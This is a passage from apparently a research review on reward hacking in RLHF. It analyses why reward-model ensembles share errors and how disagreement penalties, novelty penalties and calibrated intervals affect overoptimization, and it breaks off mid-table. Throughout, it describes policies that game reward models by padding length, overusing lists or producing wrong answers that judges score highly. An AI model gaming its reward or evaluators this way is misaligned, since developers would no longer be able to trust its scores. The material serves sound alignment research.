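With the smallest reward models, the extra optimization did harm in all three cases, but least with the pretraining ensemble. At 770 million parameters, only the pretraining ensemble gained from it. At 3 billion, all three gained, and the two kinds of ensemble performed almost equally well.

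Subtracting the standard deviation had no consistent effect here. On Helpfulness, with the smallest reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.025, it raised the fine-tuning ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. With 3-billion-parameter models and a coefficient of 0.01, it slightly lowered the fine-tuning ensemble's score and slightly raised the pretraining ensemble's. A variance penalty clearly helped under PPO in Coste and colleagues' simulation, but that simulation leaves out the biases that ensemble members can learn from annotators.

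The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to judge which of two responses was better. PaLM 2 also preferred responses obtained with ensembles to those obtained with single reward models. After reinforcement learning, however, its judgments revealed more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator's had, so an evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can evidently miss some of it.

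On XSum/NLI, ensembles helped only a little, and varying the pretraining made hardly any difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing short summaries.

### Features that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors directly. They trained one policy against a pretraining ensemble and separate policies against its individual members, all with 770 million parameters, and measured how the policies' responses changed during training. If the members' errors had been unrelated, the separate policies should have drifted in different directions.

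On Helpfulness, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data but roughly half of the responses from the policy trained against the ensemble. The policies trained against three of the members produced lists at a similar rate.

On TL;DR, summaries from the policy trained against the ensemble doubled in length, as did the longest passage each copied from the post. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but the optimized summaries went far beyond what was typical of the preference data. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. On each task, the policies trained against individual members changed in the same ways as the ensemble's policy.

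These hacks seem to have different causes. The preference for length can be traced to the labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are generally over-represented among preferred responses, so reward models can learn length as a substitute for quality. The preference for lists has no obvious source, since lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. In XSum/NLI, the reward model may not have been wrong. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that the article could fail to support, so it may deserve a high score for factual accuracy and still be a poor summary. An accurate uncertainty estimate would give no warning in that case, because the problem is what the developer chose to reward.

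The evidence has gaps. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked length and format, which don't directly measure quality. They inferred agreement among the members mainly from the similar behavior of the separate policies, and did not report the spread of the members' scores on the hacked responses. Only three of the five members' policies reached the same level of list use as the ensemble's policy. The other two members may have rewarded lists less, or their policies may have reached high scores another way.

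Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad cases but underestimate it far from the training data. This may happen because all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Disagreement between reward models can grow and still fail to prevent overoptimization of an error they share. Suppose three reward models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra sentence, because longer summaries were slightly better in the training data. With one extra sentence, their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.1. With ten, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1. Disagreement is ten times as large, but the mean minus the standard deviation has also risen, from 0.9 to 9. Longer summaries still get a higher penalized score, and only a penalty of more than ten standard deviations would reverse that.

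Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in other methods that don't measure distance from the training data, such as Monte Carlo dropout. They recommend estimates that represent this distance explicitly. One attempt is the last-layer estimate from Zhang and colleagues (2024), which measures how well the training data cover a response's features.

### How disagreement and shared error divide the total

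Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can and cannot measure. They write the score that member j gives to response y as

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y).

Here q is the true reward, b_j is a constant for the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies between responses and averages to zero across them. Of b_j and e_j, only e_j affects which response to a prompt wins.

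Suppose that an ensemble has J members, that each member's error has variance σ², and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The average of the J errors has variance

Var(mean error) = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

This follows from expanding the square of the sum, which gives J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², all divided by J². If disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and the constants b_j are the same for all members, its expected value is

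E[disagreement] = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ². Averaging removes the part of the error that appears as disagreement, and the rest stays in the ensemble's score. If the constants differ between members, disagreement also includes the spread of those constants unless the scores are centered.

The next table applies the formulas to four members, each with an error variance of 1. Its last column gives J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of independent members whose average would have the same error variance as the ensemble's average.

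| Error correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean error | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

When the correlation between members' errors rises from 0.5 to 0.9, disagreement falls by 80% and the variance of the ensemble's error rises by 48%. A developer who used disagreement to measure risk would wrongly conclude that the ensemble had become much more reliable.

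Disagreement can also stay the same while the risk grows. In the row for ρ = 0.5, each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.5 and an individual part with variance 0.5. If the shared part's variance rises to 4.5, expected disagreement remains 0.375 because it depends only on the individual parts. The variance of the mean error, however, rises from 0.625 to 4.625.

Optimization makes the shared part more important. In the row for ρ = 0.5, the shared part accounts for half of each member's error variance but 80% (0.5/0.625) of the variance of the mean error. If the errors are Gaussian and independent of true reward, 80% of the average overstatement in a best-of-n winner's score comes from the shared part. Under these assumptions, the mean error and the disagreement are also independent, so the winner would have no more disagreement than a randomly chosen response, and a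 penalty on disagreement would only add noise to the selection.

Real ensembles don't fit this model exactly. In Coste and colleagues' simulation, the variance between proxies grew when PPO optimized their mean, so the size of the errors must have depended on the response. If unusual responses tend to have both large individual and large shared errors, disagreement can indirectly indicate the shared ones.

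Afrin and Shihab also derive how much best-of-n can exploit the mean error. If its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, the ensemble's score overstates the winner's true reward by at most

√(2v · log n)

on average, apart from the constant for the prompt. At n = 64 and σ² = 1, the limit is 2.88 points for a single reward model. For an ensemble of four it is 1.44 points with independent errors, 2.28 with a correlation of 0.5 and 2.77 with a correlation of 0.9. Adding members helps less and less, since v can't fall below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of members would leave the limit at 2.04.

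### Internal scores cannot identify a shared error

Could a more sophisticated statistic find the shared error in the members' scores? Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add h to the true reward and subtract it from every member's error. Member j's score is then

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j,

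which is the same as before. Every statistic computed from the scores is therefore also the same, including disagreement, but the mean error has changed by −h. Since h was arbitrary, the scores are compatible with any pattern of shared error.

Suppose four reward models all give response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1.

| | Score from all four models | True reward, case 1 | Error, case 1 | True reward, case 2 | Error, case 2 |
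|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The ensemble is perfect in the first case and picks the worse response in the second, but disagreement is zero in both. Adding a hundred more models that gave the same scores would not help tell the cases apart.

The proof rules out a guarantee but still allows useful correlations. A developer may have good reason to assume that shared errors are larger where disagreement is high, or that they have some other structure. But checking such an assumption requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or problems with known solutions.

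Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in an outside evaluator's judgments looks exactly like an error shared by all the ensemble's members. In a simulation with four members and a true mean-error variance of 0.625, evaluator noise with variance 0.5 raised the estimate to 1.121 but did not change the members' disagreement. Afrin and Shihab correct the estimate by using two evaluators with unrelated errors and taking the covariance of the two sets of apparent errors, which gave 0.623.

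Evaluators with unrelated errors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key. The choice of evaluator heavily affected estimates of how much quality an ensemble had lost.

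### An audit on mathematics problems

GSM8K problems have known answers, so a test on them doesn't need a learned evaluator. Afrin and Shihab took five public reward models, three based on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral, and formed all 31 possible ensembles. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 problems. They used 200 of the problems to fit and calibrate the methods and the remaining 120 for the final comparison.

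The largest ensemble did modestly better than its members. At n = 32, it selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The improvement was clearer in how much it overstated the selected answer's quality, which fell by 0.107 on the common score scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

The next table compares ways of using the five models' scores. The counts follow from the reported averages over the 120 test problems.

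| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model on the calibration data | 9 |
| CARE, which models hidden causes of correlated scores | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights chosen to reduce correlated error | 13 |

None of the differences from the plain mean is statistically clear. The disagreement penalty got one more of the 120 problems right than the plain mean did, although Afrin and Shihab had tuned its strength on separate data. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer to 44 of the problems, so every rule missed most of the available improvement.

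The test had little power to distinguish between the rules because the generator solved only 3% of items, leaving few correct answers to find. The results also cover only one benchmark and one very small generator. They are consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that averaging provides most of an ensemble's benefit, but they don't rule out a useful gain from a penalty.

In an earlier audit, Afrin and Shihab used a held-out Llama reward model to evaluate responses from two small generators. An ensemble of four reward models had about the same error variance as 1.5 independent members would. At n = 32, the ensemble overstated the selected response's quality by 33% less than a single model did with one generator and 46% less with the other. The gap in quality between the selected response and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%, so a less inflated score doesn't guarantee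 an equally large improvement in the response. The audit compared one ensemble with one single model, so some of the difference may come from the choice of models. Noise in the evaluator may also have made the errors look more correlated than they were.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Correlated errors are common among language models in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

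Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. The regression by Kim and colleagues predicts an agreement rate of 60% for two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Building an ensemble from more accurate reward models may therefore reduce the number of errors but make a larger share of them undetectable from disagreement among its members.

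*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the same effect in language models acting as judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for equivalent independent members, the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 · 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

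Kohli found a similar result on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two responses. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. More elaborate voting rules barely helped.

Kohli's results also show that disagreement can help detect errors on ordinary data and still miss errors that optimization could exploit. On 1,000 items from one of the sentence datasets, the majority was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed and 9% of those where they were unanimous. Disagreement therefore separated easier items from harder ones. But 29 of the panel's 280 errors were unanimous, and a penalty on disagreement would not have affected them. If the nine judges had been independent, with the same individual accuracy, they would have made almost no unanimous errors.

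*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

These measurements come from general language models answering fixed questions. Reward models trained on the same preference data might share more errors, and optimization would favor the responses where they do. The exact correlations therefore don't carry over to RLHF.

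### Diversity from pretraining and its limits

An obvious remedy is to build ensembles from models that differ more. Gleave and Irving attributed the poor performance of their uncertainty estimates to a shared pretrained model, and results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this explanation. Changing only the pretraining seed made reward models disagree more and made their ensembles more robust. Those models still had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same web text, so ensembles of models from different developers might do better.

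Pretraining leaves lasting differences in reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, each based on Llama or Gemma, score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, yet the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one variations of "Love".

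Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained language models. They also trained their own reward models from both bases with the same data and settings, and found the difference surprisingly durable. Ensemble members from different families would disagree about such answers, and averaging their scores would dilute each family's bias.

Formatting biases can also come from a shared base model. *SteerRM* (2026) identifies internal features related to Markdown formatting in one reward model based on Llama 3.1. Suppressing the same features in other reward models with that base also reduced their formatting bias, though it sometimes lowered accuracy on easier comparisons. Reward models that share a base may therefore make the same formatting errors even if different teams trained them.

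Changing the base model can't remove an error that comes from the labels, such as a bias toward length. Models from different developers can also share errors. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the average error correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all between judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges.

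*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) found a small benefit from choosing ensemble members by how much new information each adds. This method favored models from different families. Its five-member ensemble had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for an ensemble of the five most accurate models.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests diversity under optimization more directly. It trains a Qwen model on math problems without using their answers. Four language models from different families judge each solution, and the reward is the average log-probability they assign to "Yes". Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward continued to rise.

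The four judges had different developers and pretraining, but the policy still learned to produce incorrect solutions that raised their average score. One of the judges was the Qwen model being trained, so part of the rise may reflect changes in its own judgments. The judges were also general language models following a prompt, not reward models trained on preference comparisons. Since the reward was a plain average, the experiment doesn't show whether penalizing disagreement among the judges would have prevented the decline.

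## Experiments that change the uncertainty estimate

If better uncertainty estimates reduce reward hacking, replacing a poor estimate with a better one should raise true reward when everything else stays the same. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 change the estimate or how an optimizer uses it. In each case, some of the gain may come from more conservative optimization rather than from the estimate itself.

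### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize responses that look unlike the ones a policy usually produces. Their method, caution, reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. It works as follows:

1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy. They need no quality labels.
2. Pass each response through the first ten layers of the frozen reward model and record the resulting features T(x, y).
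3. Train a second network P to predict those features.
4. For a new response, compute the prediction error α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖². The error should be small for familiar responses and larger for unusual ones.
5. Return the response with the highest r(x, y) − λ · α(x, y).

The experiments put r and α on a common scale and treat λ as a mixing weight, from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 responses per problem, and a small public reward model scored them. Yu and colleagues trained P only on answers to GSM8K training problems and tested the method on other GSM8K problems, the harder mathematics of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n and the accuracy at n = 512.

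| Selection rule | GSM8K, peak → final | MATH-500, peak → final | BigBench-Hard, peak → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues say accuracy there improves steadily with n, but in their results it ends 1.5 points below its peak.

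On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty did better without the reward model. This is odd for an uncertainty estimate, which should indicate how far to trust a score, not which response is best. At n = 1 every rule returns the same response, so a single response to a BigBench-Hard problem is right at most 17.3% of the time. The penalty alone reached 22.1% at n = 512, so familiarity must itself have been a sign of correctness.

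Formatting may be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues explain that many responses to easy problems contain the right answer but don't present it in the required format, and the penalty filters these out. In one of their examples, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. A simple rule that rejected badly formatted answers would have been a useful comparison.

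They tested whether the reward model's features matter, by training P to predict the output of a randomly initialized network instead. This version also penalizes unfamiliarity, but the features have no learned meaning.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model features, peak | 78.9% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
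| Random features, peak | 78.9% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Reward model features, final | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Random features, final | 71.2% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

Random features slightly reduced the decline but never raised the peak. At λ = 0.8, they recovered 3.7 points of final accuracy, compared with 9.8 for the reward model's features.

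A more accurate predictor did not improve final accuracy. Two versions of P with the same architecture as the target had a prediction loss of 0.127 and final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%. Four simpler versions had about twice the loss but reached final accuracies between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues think that the more accurate versions also predicted the features of unusual responses well, which left less contrast between familiar and unfamiliar responses. Six versions on one benchmark are weak evidence, but they show how an estimator can improve on typical data while getting worse at estimating uncertainty.

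The paper also proves that caution can beat ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. Responses are Gaussian feature vectors, true reward depends on a few directions in feature space, and the reward model errs only in the others. Penalizing movement in those others therefore removes errors without lowering quality. The assumption that they don't affect quality fails when a response is unusual because it is very good. In the same setting, ordinary best-of-n keeps improving as n grows and stays a fixed fraction behind the best available response, so the theorem doesn't explain the decline seen in the experiments.

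### When the size of the uncertainty matters

Caution's penalty is a squared distance between feature vectors, not a probability, so it has no calibration error. Yu and colleagues don't report how well the penalty detects the reward model's errors. Caution's success on GSM8K shows that an uncertainty penalty can reduce hacking without being calibrated.

Multiplying every penalty by ten and dividing their weight λ by ten doesn't change which responses best-of-n returns. A method that tunes λ therefore needs the penalties to have the right relative sizes, while tuning sets the overall scale. But tuning λ well requires some measurement of true reward.

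Hahami and colleagues show what happens if a principle sets the strength of the penalty instead. Their paper is purely theoretical. They imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of scores p with a less favorable one, Q, and pays for the change in KL divergence. The cautious score of a response is the lowest value the adversary can achieve:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

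The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each possible score r by a factor proportional to e^(−r/β), which shifts weight toward low scores. Substituting this choice gives −β · log E[e^(−r/β)], the expression behind the ensemble rules described earlier, which equals μ − σ²/(2β) for normal scores with mean μ and variance σ². A variance penalty therefore follows if the scores are roughly normal, the developer wants protection against an adversary, and the adversary is penalized by KL divergence.

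Hahami and colleagues also derive a score without the adversary, by averaging e^(r/β), the weight that the optimal policy gives a response, over the possible values of r. High values dominate this average, so if r is normally distributed, the score is μ + σ²/(2β), which gives uncertain responses a bonus instead of a penalty. The case for a penalty therefore depends on expecting the optimizer to seek out errors.

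If the developer uses the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, the coefficient on the variance is fixed at 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. A response with a standard deviation of 0.5 then loses 1.25 points, but it loses 5 points if the estimated standard deviation is double the true value. Hahami and colleagues conclude that calibration becomes essential under this rule, and they suggest that a freely tuned λ may have been compensating for miscalibration in earlier work. They also note that the two uses of β are conceptually separate, so a developer doesn't have to use the same value for both.

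The normal approximation can be badly wrong, for example when eight members of an ensemble score a response at 4 and two score it at 0.

| β | Exact cautious score | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −11.02 |

At β = 0.1 the approximation is far below the lowest score from any member, and no weighted average of the members' scores could be that low. Subtracting a large multiple of the variance from the mean is therefore risky when a few members give very low scores and the rest agree with each other.

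### Calibrated intervals in reinforcement learning

Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling, a method by Pan and colleagues, uses the size of the uncertainty. They designed it for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

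The reward model estimates several quantiles of the rating that a response would receive. For the quantile at level τ, the training loss is τ per point when the estimate is too low and 1 − τ per point when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate adds nine times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size, so training pushes the estimate up until about 90% of ratings fall below it. The reward is the estimated median.

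Quantiles divide the rating scale into bins of equal estimated probability. For each held-out response, the method finds the narrowest single bin, then the narrowest block of two adjacent bins, and so on, until the block includes the actual rating. It then picks a number of bins large enough for most held-out responses and uses that number for every new response. This is a form of conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage.

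Suppose there are 999 held-out responses and the target is 90% coverage. The method uses the 900th smallest count. If a new response is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks. It is among the lowest 900 with 90% probability, and in that case the interval contains the rating. The argument doesn't require accurate quantile estimates, since poor estimates lead to wider intervals.

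The guarantee is for coverage averaged over responses. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response, but only as the held-out set grows without limit and the quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles.

Training can break the exchangeability that both results need. If one kind of response makes up 1% of the held-out data and its intervals never contain the true rating, average coverage can still be 90%. If the policy then learns to produce that kind of response half the time, coverage falls to about 45%. Pan and colleagues report no reinforcement learning results and did not check coverage on policy outputs, but they acknowledge that severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable.

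The interval's width also may not measure the right kind of uncertainty. Quantile regression learns how much ratings vary among similar responses, which is largely label noise. Its loss does not make the interval wider for a response unlike any in the training data.

The method converts each width into a noise variance vᵢ and replaces the usual advantage with

(s² / (s² + vᵢ)) · (rᵢ − μ)/s,

where μ is the group's mean score and s² is the variance of its scores minus the average vᵢ. Responses with wide intervals get less weight. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group of four, in which a padded response gets a score of 20 and a good, concise one gets 8. The padded response raises the mean to 9, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15.

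Their formula solves only half of this problem. If vᵢ is 100 for the padded response and 1 for the others, the padded response's advantage falls to about +0.40, but the good response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22. The mean still includes the inflated score, so the good response stays below the mean, and dividing by the smaller s makes its advantage more negative.

The formula also makes training more conservative regardless of which responses are uncertain. When every vᵢ in a group is the same, every advantage is multiplied by the ratio of s to the group's standard deviation, although Pan and colleagues say the method then reduces to ordinary GRPO. If noise makes up three quarters of the variance, updates are half as large. The method shrinks updates further by making the noise variance four times too large. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but a normal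 distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. A future GRPO experiment would need to compare the method with a run that shrinks every update by the same average amount.

### Recalibrating process reward models

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald et al., 2025) changed calibration directly and measured the effect at inference time. It studied process reward models, whose score for a partial solution can be read as the probability that the finished solution will be correct. That probability depends on which language model finishes the solution, but the reward model has no information about which one will. It therefore tends to overestimate the success of weaker language models, and of all language models on hard problems.

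To measure this, Park and colleagues had each generator continue a partial solution eight times and counted the correct results. Using 500 training questions, they fine-tuned a small part of the reward model for each generator to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The table shows results for a reward model from the Qwen family on MATH500 and on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with much harder problems. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted and observed success.

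| Generator and benchmark | Brier score, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.279 → 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.098 → 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.194 → 0.003 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.414 → 0.069 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

Both measures improved for all six generators on both benchmarks, but a variant of ECE that gives every bin equal weight got slightly worse for two generators on MATH500. The result for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is near-perfect, but that model solves only 0.4% of the problems, so a constant prediction of zero would score about as well.

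The recalibrated probabilities do not choose the answer in the best-of-n experiments. They decide how many answers to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

For a 99% chance of at least one correct answer (C = 0.99), 44 attempts are needed if each has a 10% chance of being correct (p = 0.1), and two if p = 0.9. If the reward model estimates p as 0.9 when it is really 0.1, sampling stops after two attempts, with only a 19% chance that either is correct. Park and colleagues used the cautious 10% quantile for p, capped the number of attempts at 64, and used the original reward model to choose the final answer.

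With Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, a single response was correct 22.6% of the time, and best-of-64 was correct 47.6% of the time. Budgets based on the original scores averaged about one response per question, so accuracy stayed at 22.8%. Budgets based on recalibrated scores averaged 41 responses, and accuracy rose to 46.2%. Calibration helped here because the procedure used the probability itself. It helped by allowing more optimization, so the result is little evidence about whether calibration protects against hacking.

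A comparison of three process reward models is more relevant to reward hacking. The last column gives accuracy with R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, where a single response is correct 75.6% of the time.

| Reward model | Original calibration | Cases where best-of-64 did worse than one response | Best-of-64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Poor | 1 of 12 | 86.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | Poor | 1 of 12 | 84.8% |
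| ReasonEval | Fairly good | 8 of 12 | 62.8% |

The best-calibrated model was by far the worst at choosing answers. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, but the result has a simple explanation. A model can be well calibrated on a mixed set of questions by predicting how hard each question is, without being able to tell which answer to the same question is better, as best-of-n requires. If a model scored every answer with the true success rate for its question, it would be perfectly calibrated but would select answers no better than chance.

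### Gains from general conservatism

With ReasonEval, conservatism also helped without good uncertainty estimates. For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, adaptive budgets based on ReasonEval's recalibrated scores averaged 11 responses and raised accuracy from 62.8% to 70.2%. Budgets based on its original scores raised accuracy to 71.9% with an average of five responses, because best-of-n was lowering accuracy and these budgets sampled less.

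For best-of-n, an uncertainty penalty should at least beat the ordinary method at its best n. Caution does so on GSM8K, where it peaked at 82.6%, compared with 79.3% for the ordinary method. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the combined score's peaks were about a point higher than the reward model's, with overlapping confidence intervals. Choosing a smaller n could also have prevented most of the decline that the combined score prevented on those two benchmarks, but finding the best n requires labels.

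Yu and colleagues also compared caution on GSM8K with more general ways of softening best-of-n, including the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues and the Poisson method of Khalaf and colleagues. Accuracy held up better with caution as n grew, and combining caution with those methods was about as stable as using it alone. This is good evidence that the gain on GSM8K came from information in the penalty.

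A stricter control would shuffle the penalties among the responses to each prompt, which would keep their sizes the same but stop them from indicating which responses were uncertain. With weights of 0.2 on a normally distributed score and 0.8 on a shuffled penalty, best-of-512 would return responses with about the same average score as best-of-2 or best-of-3. The shuffled penalty would therefore prevent most overoptimization even though it contained no information. The published experiments don't appear to include this control, and the nearest substitute is the random-feature version of caution.

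In reinforcement learning, the natural control is a stronger KL penalty. Coste and colleagues compared their ensemble penalty with one in 2023, and Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also include a sweep of KL strengths. Their method starts from the observation that the sign of the advantage determines whether training encourages or discourages a response. If hⱼ is the vector of last-layer features for response j, the smallest change in the last layer's weights that would flip the sign is

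Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

where Aⱼ is the advantage, here without division by the standard deviation, and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. Take two responses with an advantage of 1, at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average. Their Δ values are 0.5 and 0.1, so at ε = 0.05 they get weights of 0.9 and 0.5. If ε exceeds Δⱼ, the weight is negative and training pushes the other way.

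This estimate doesn't need an ensemble or, unlike AdvPO, the reward model's training data, but it treats every direction in weight space as equally uncertain. Ono and colleagues tested it with gold reward models on summarization and instruction following. It had the highest win rate in most settings, against baselines that included AdvPO and an ensemble with a variance penalty. So different estimates led to different results under similar training. However, the method's weights are all below one and aren't rescaled, so they also shrink the updates overall. Giving every response the same average weight would separate the effect of smaller updates from that of the uncertainty estimate more directly than a KL sweep.

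*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trains conventional reinforcement learning agents on deliberately corrupted rewards and compares its method with five standard algorithms as controls. Two of these limit the size of each policy update without estimating reward uncertainty. All the agents receive the same rewards and training budgets, but half of the method's uncertainty signal comes from simulated variation in human feedback, which the other algorithms don't use. Any advantage the method shows could come from that extra information or from other differences between the algorithms.

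*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data suffer more reward hacking when training continues online. In its analysis, the damage grows faster than linearly with the strength of the earlier conservatism, as the policy finds responses that fool some members of a reward ensemble. If that is right, a control that applies conservatism before online training could do badly because of this effect, making the uncertainty penalty it is compared with look better than it is.

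## Comparisons of benchmark scores with results after optimization

Researchers can test whether a held-out metric predicts overoptimization by scoring many reward models offline, optimizing a policy against each one, and correlating the scores with the results. Designers of reward model benchmarks run such experiments because developers want to choose a reward model without training a policy against every candidate.

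*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the main benchmarks, nearly all of which measure some form of accuracy. One of them, PRMBench, measures "error detection", which means finding mistakes in a mathematical solution, not predicting when the reward model itself is wrong. The evidence on uncertainty metrics therefore comes mainly from two 2024 studies that tested calibration-type metrics alongside accuracy.

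### Calibration error and regret

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) directly tested whether ECE predicts results after optimization. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. Each reward model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. The policies came from best-of-1,280 selection and from PPO without a KL penalty, on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench.

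The outcome measure is the share of the possible improvement that a proxy achieves:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy and π* the policy optimized against the gold model. If the gold score starts at 2 and reaches 5 with the gold model and 4 with the proxy, the share is 0.67. A negative value means that optimization made the policy worse. Wen and colleagues call this measure regret, although higher values are better.

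The table gives the rank correlation between several offline metrics and this outcome.

| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
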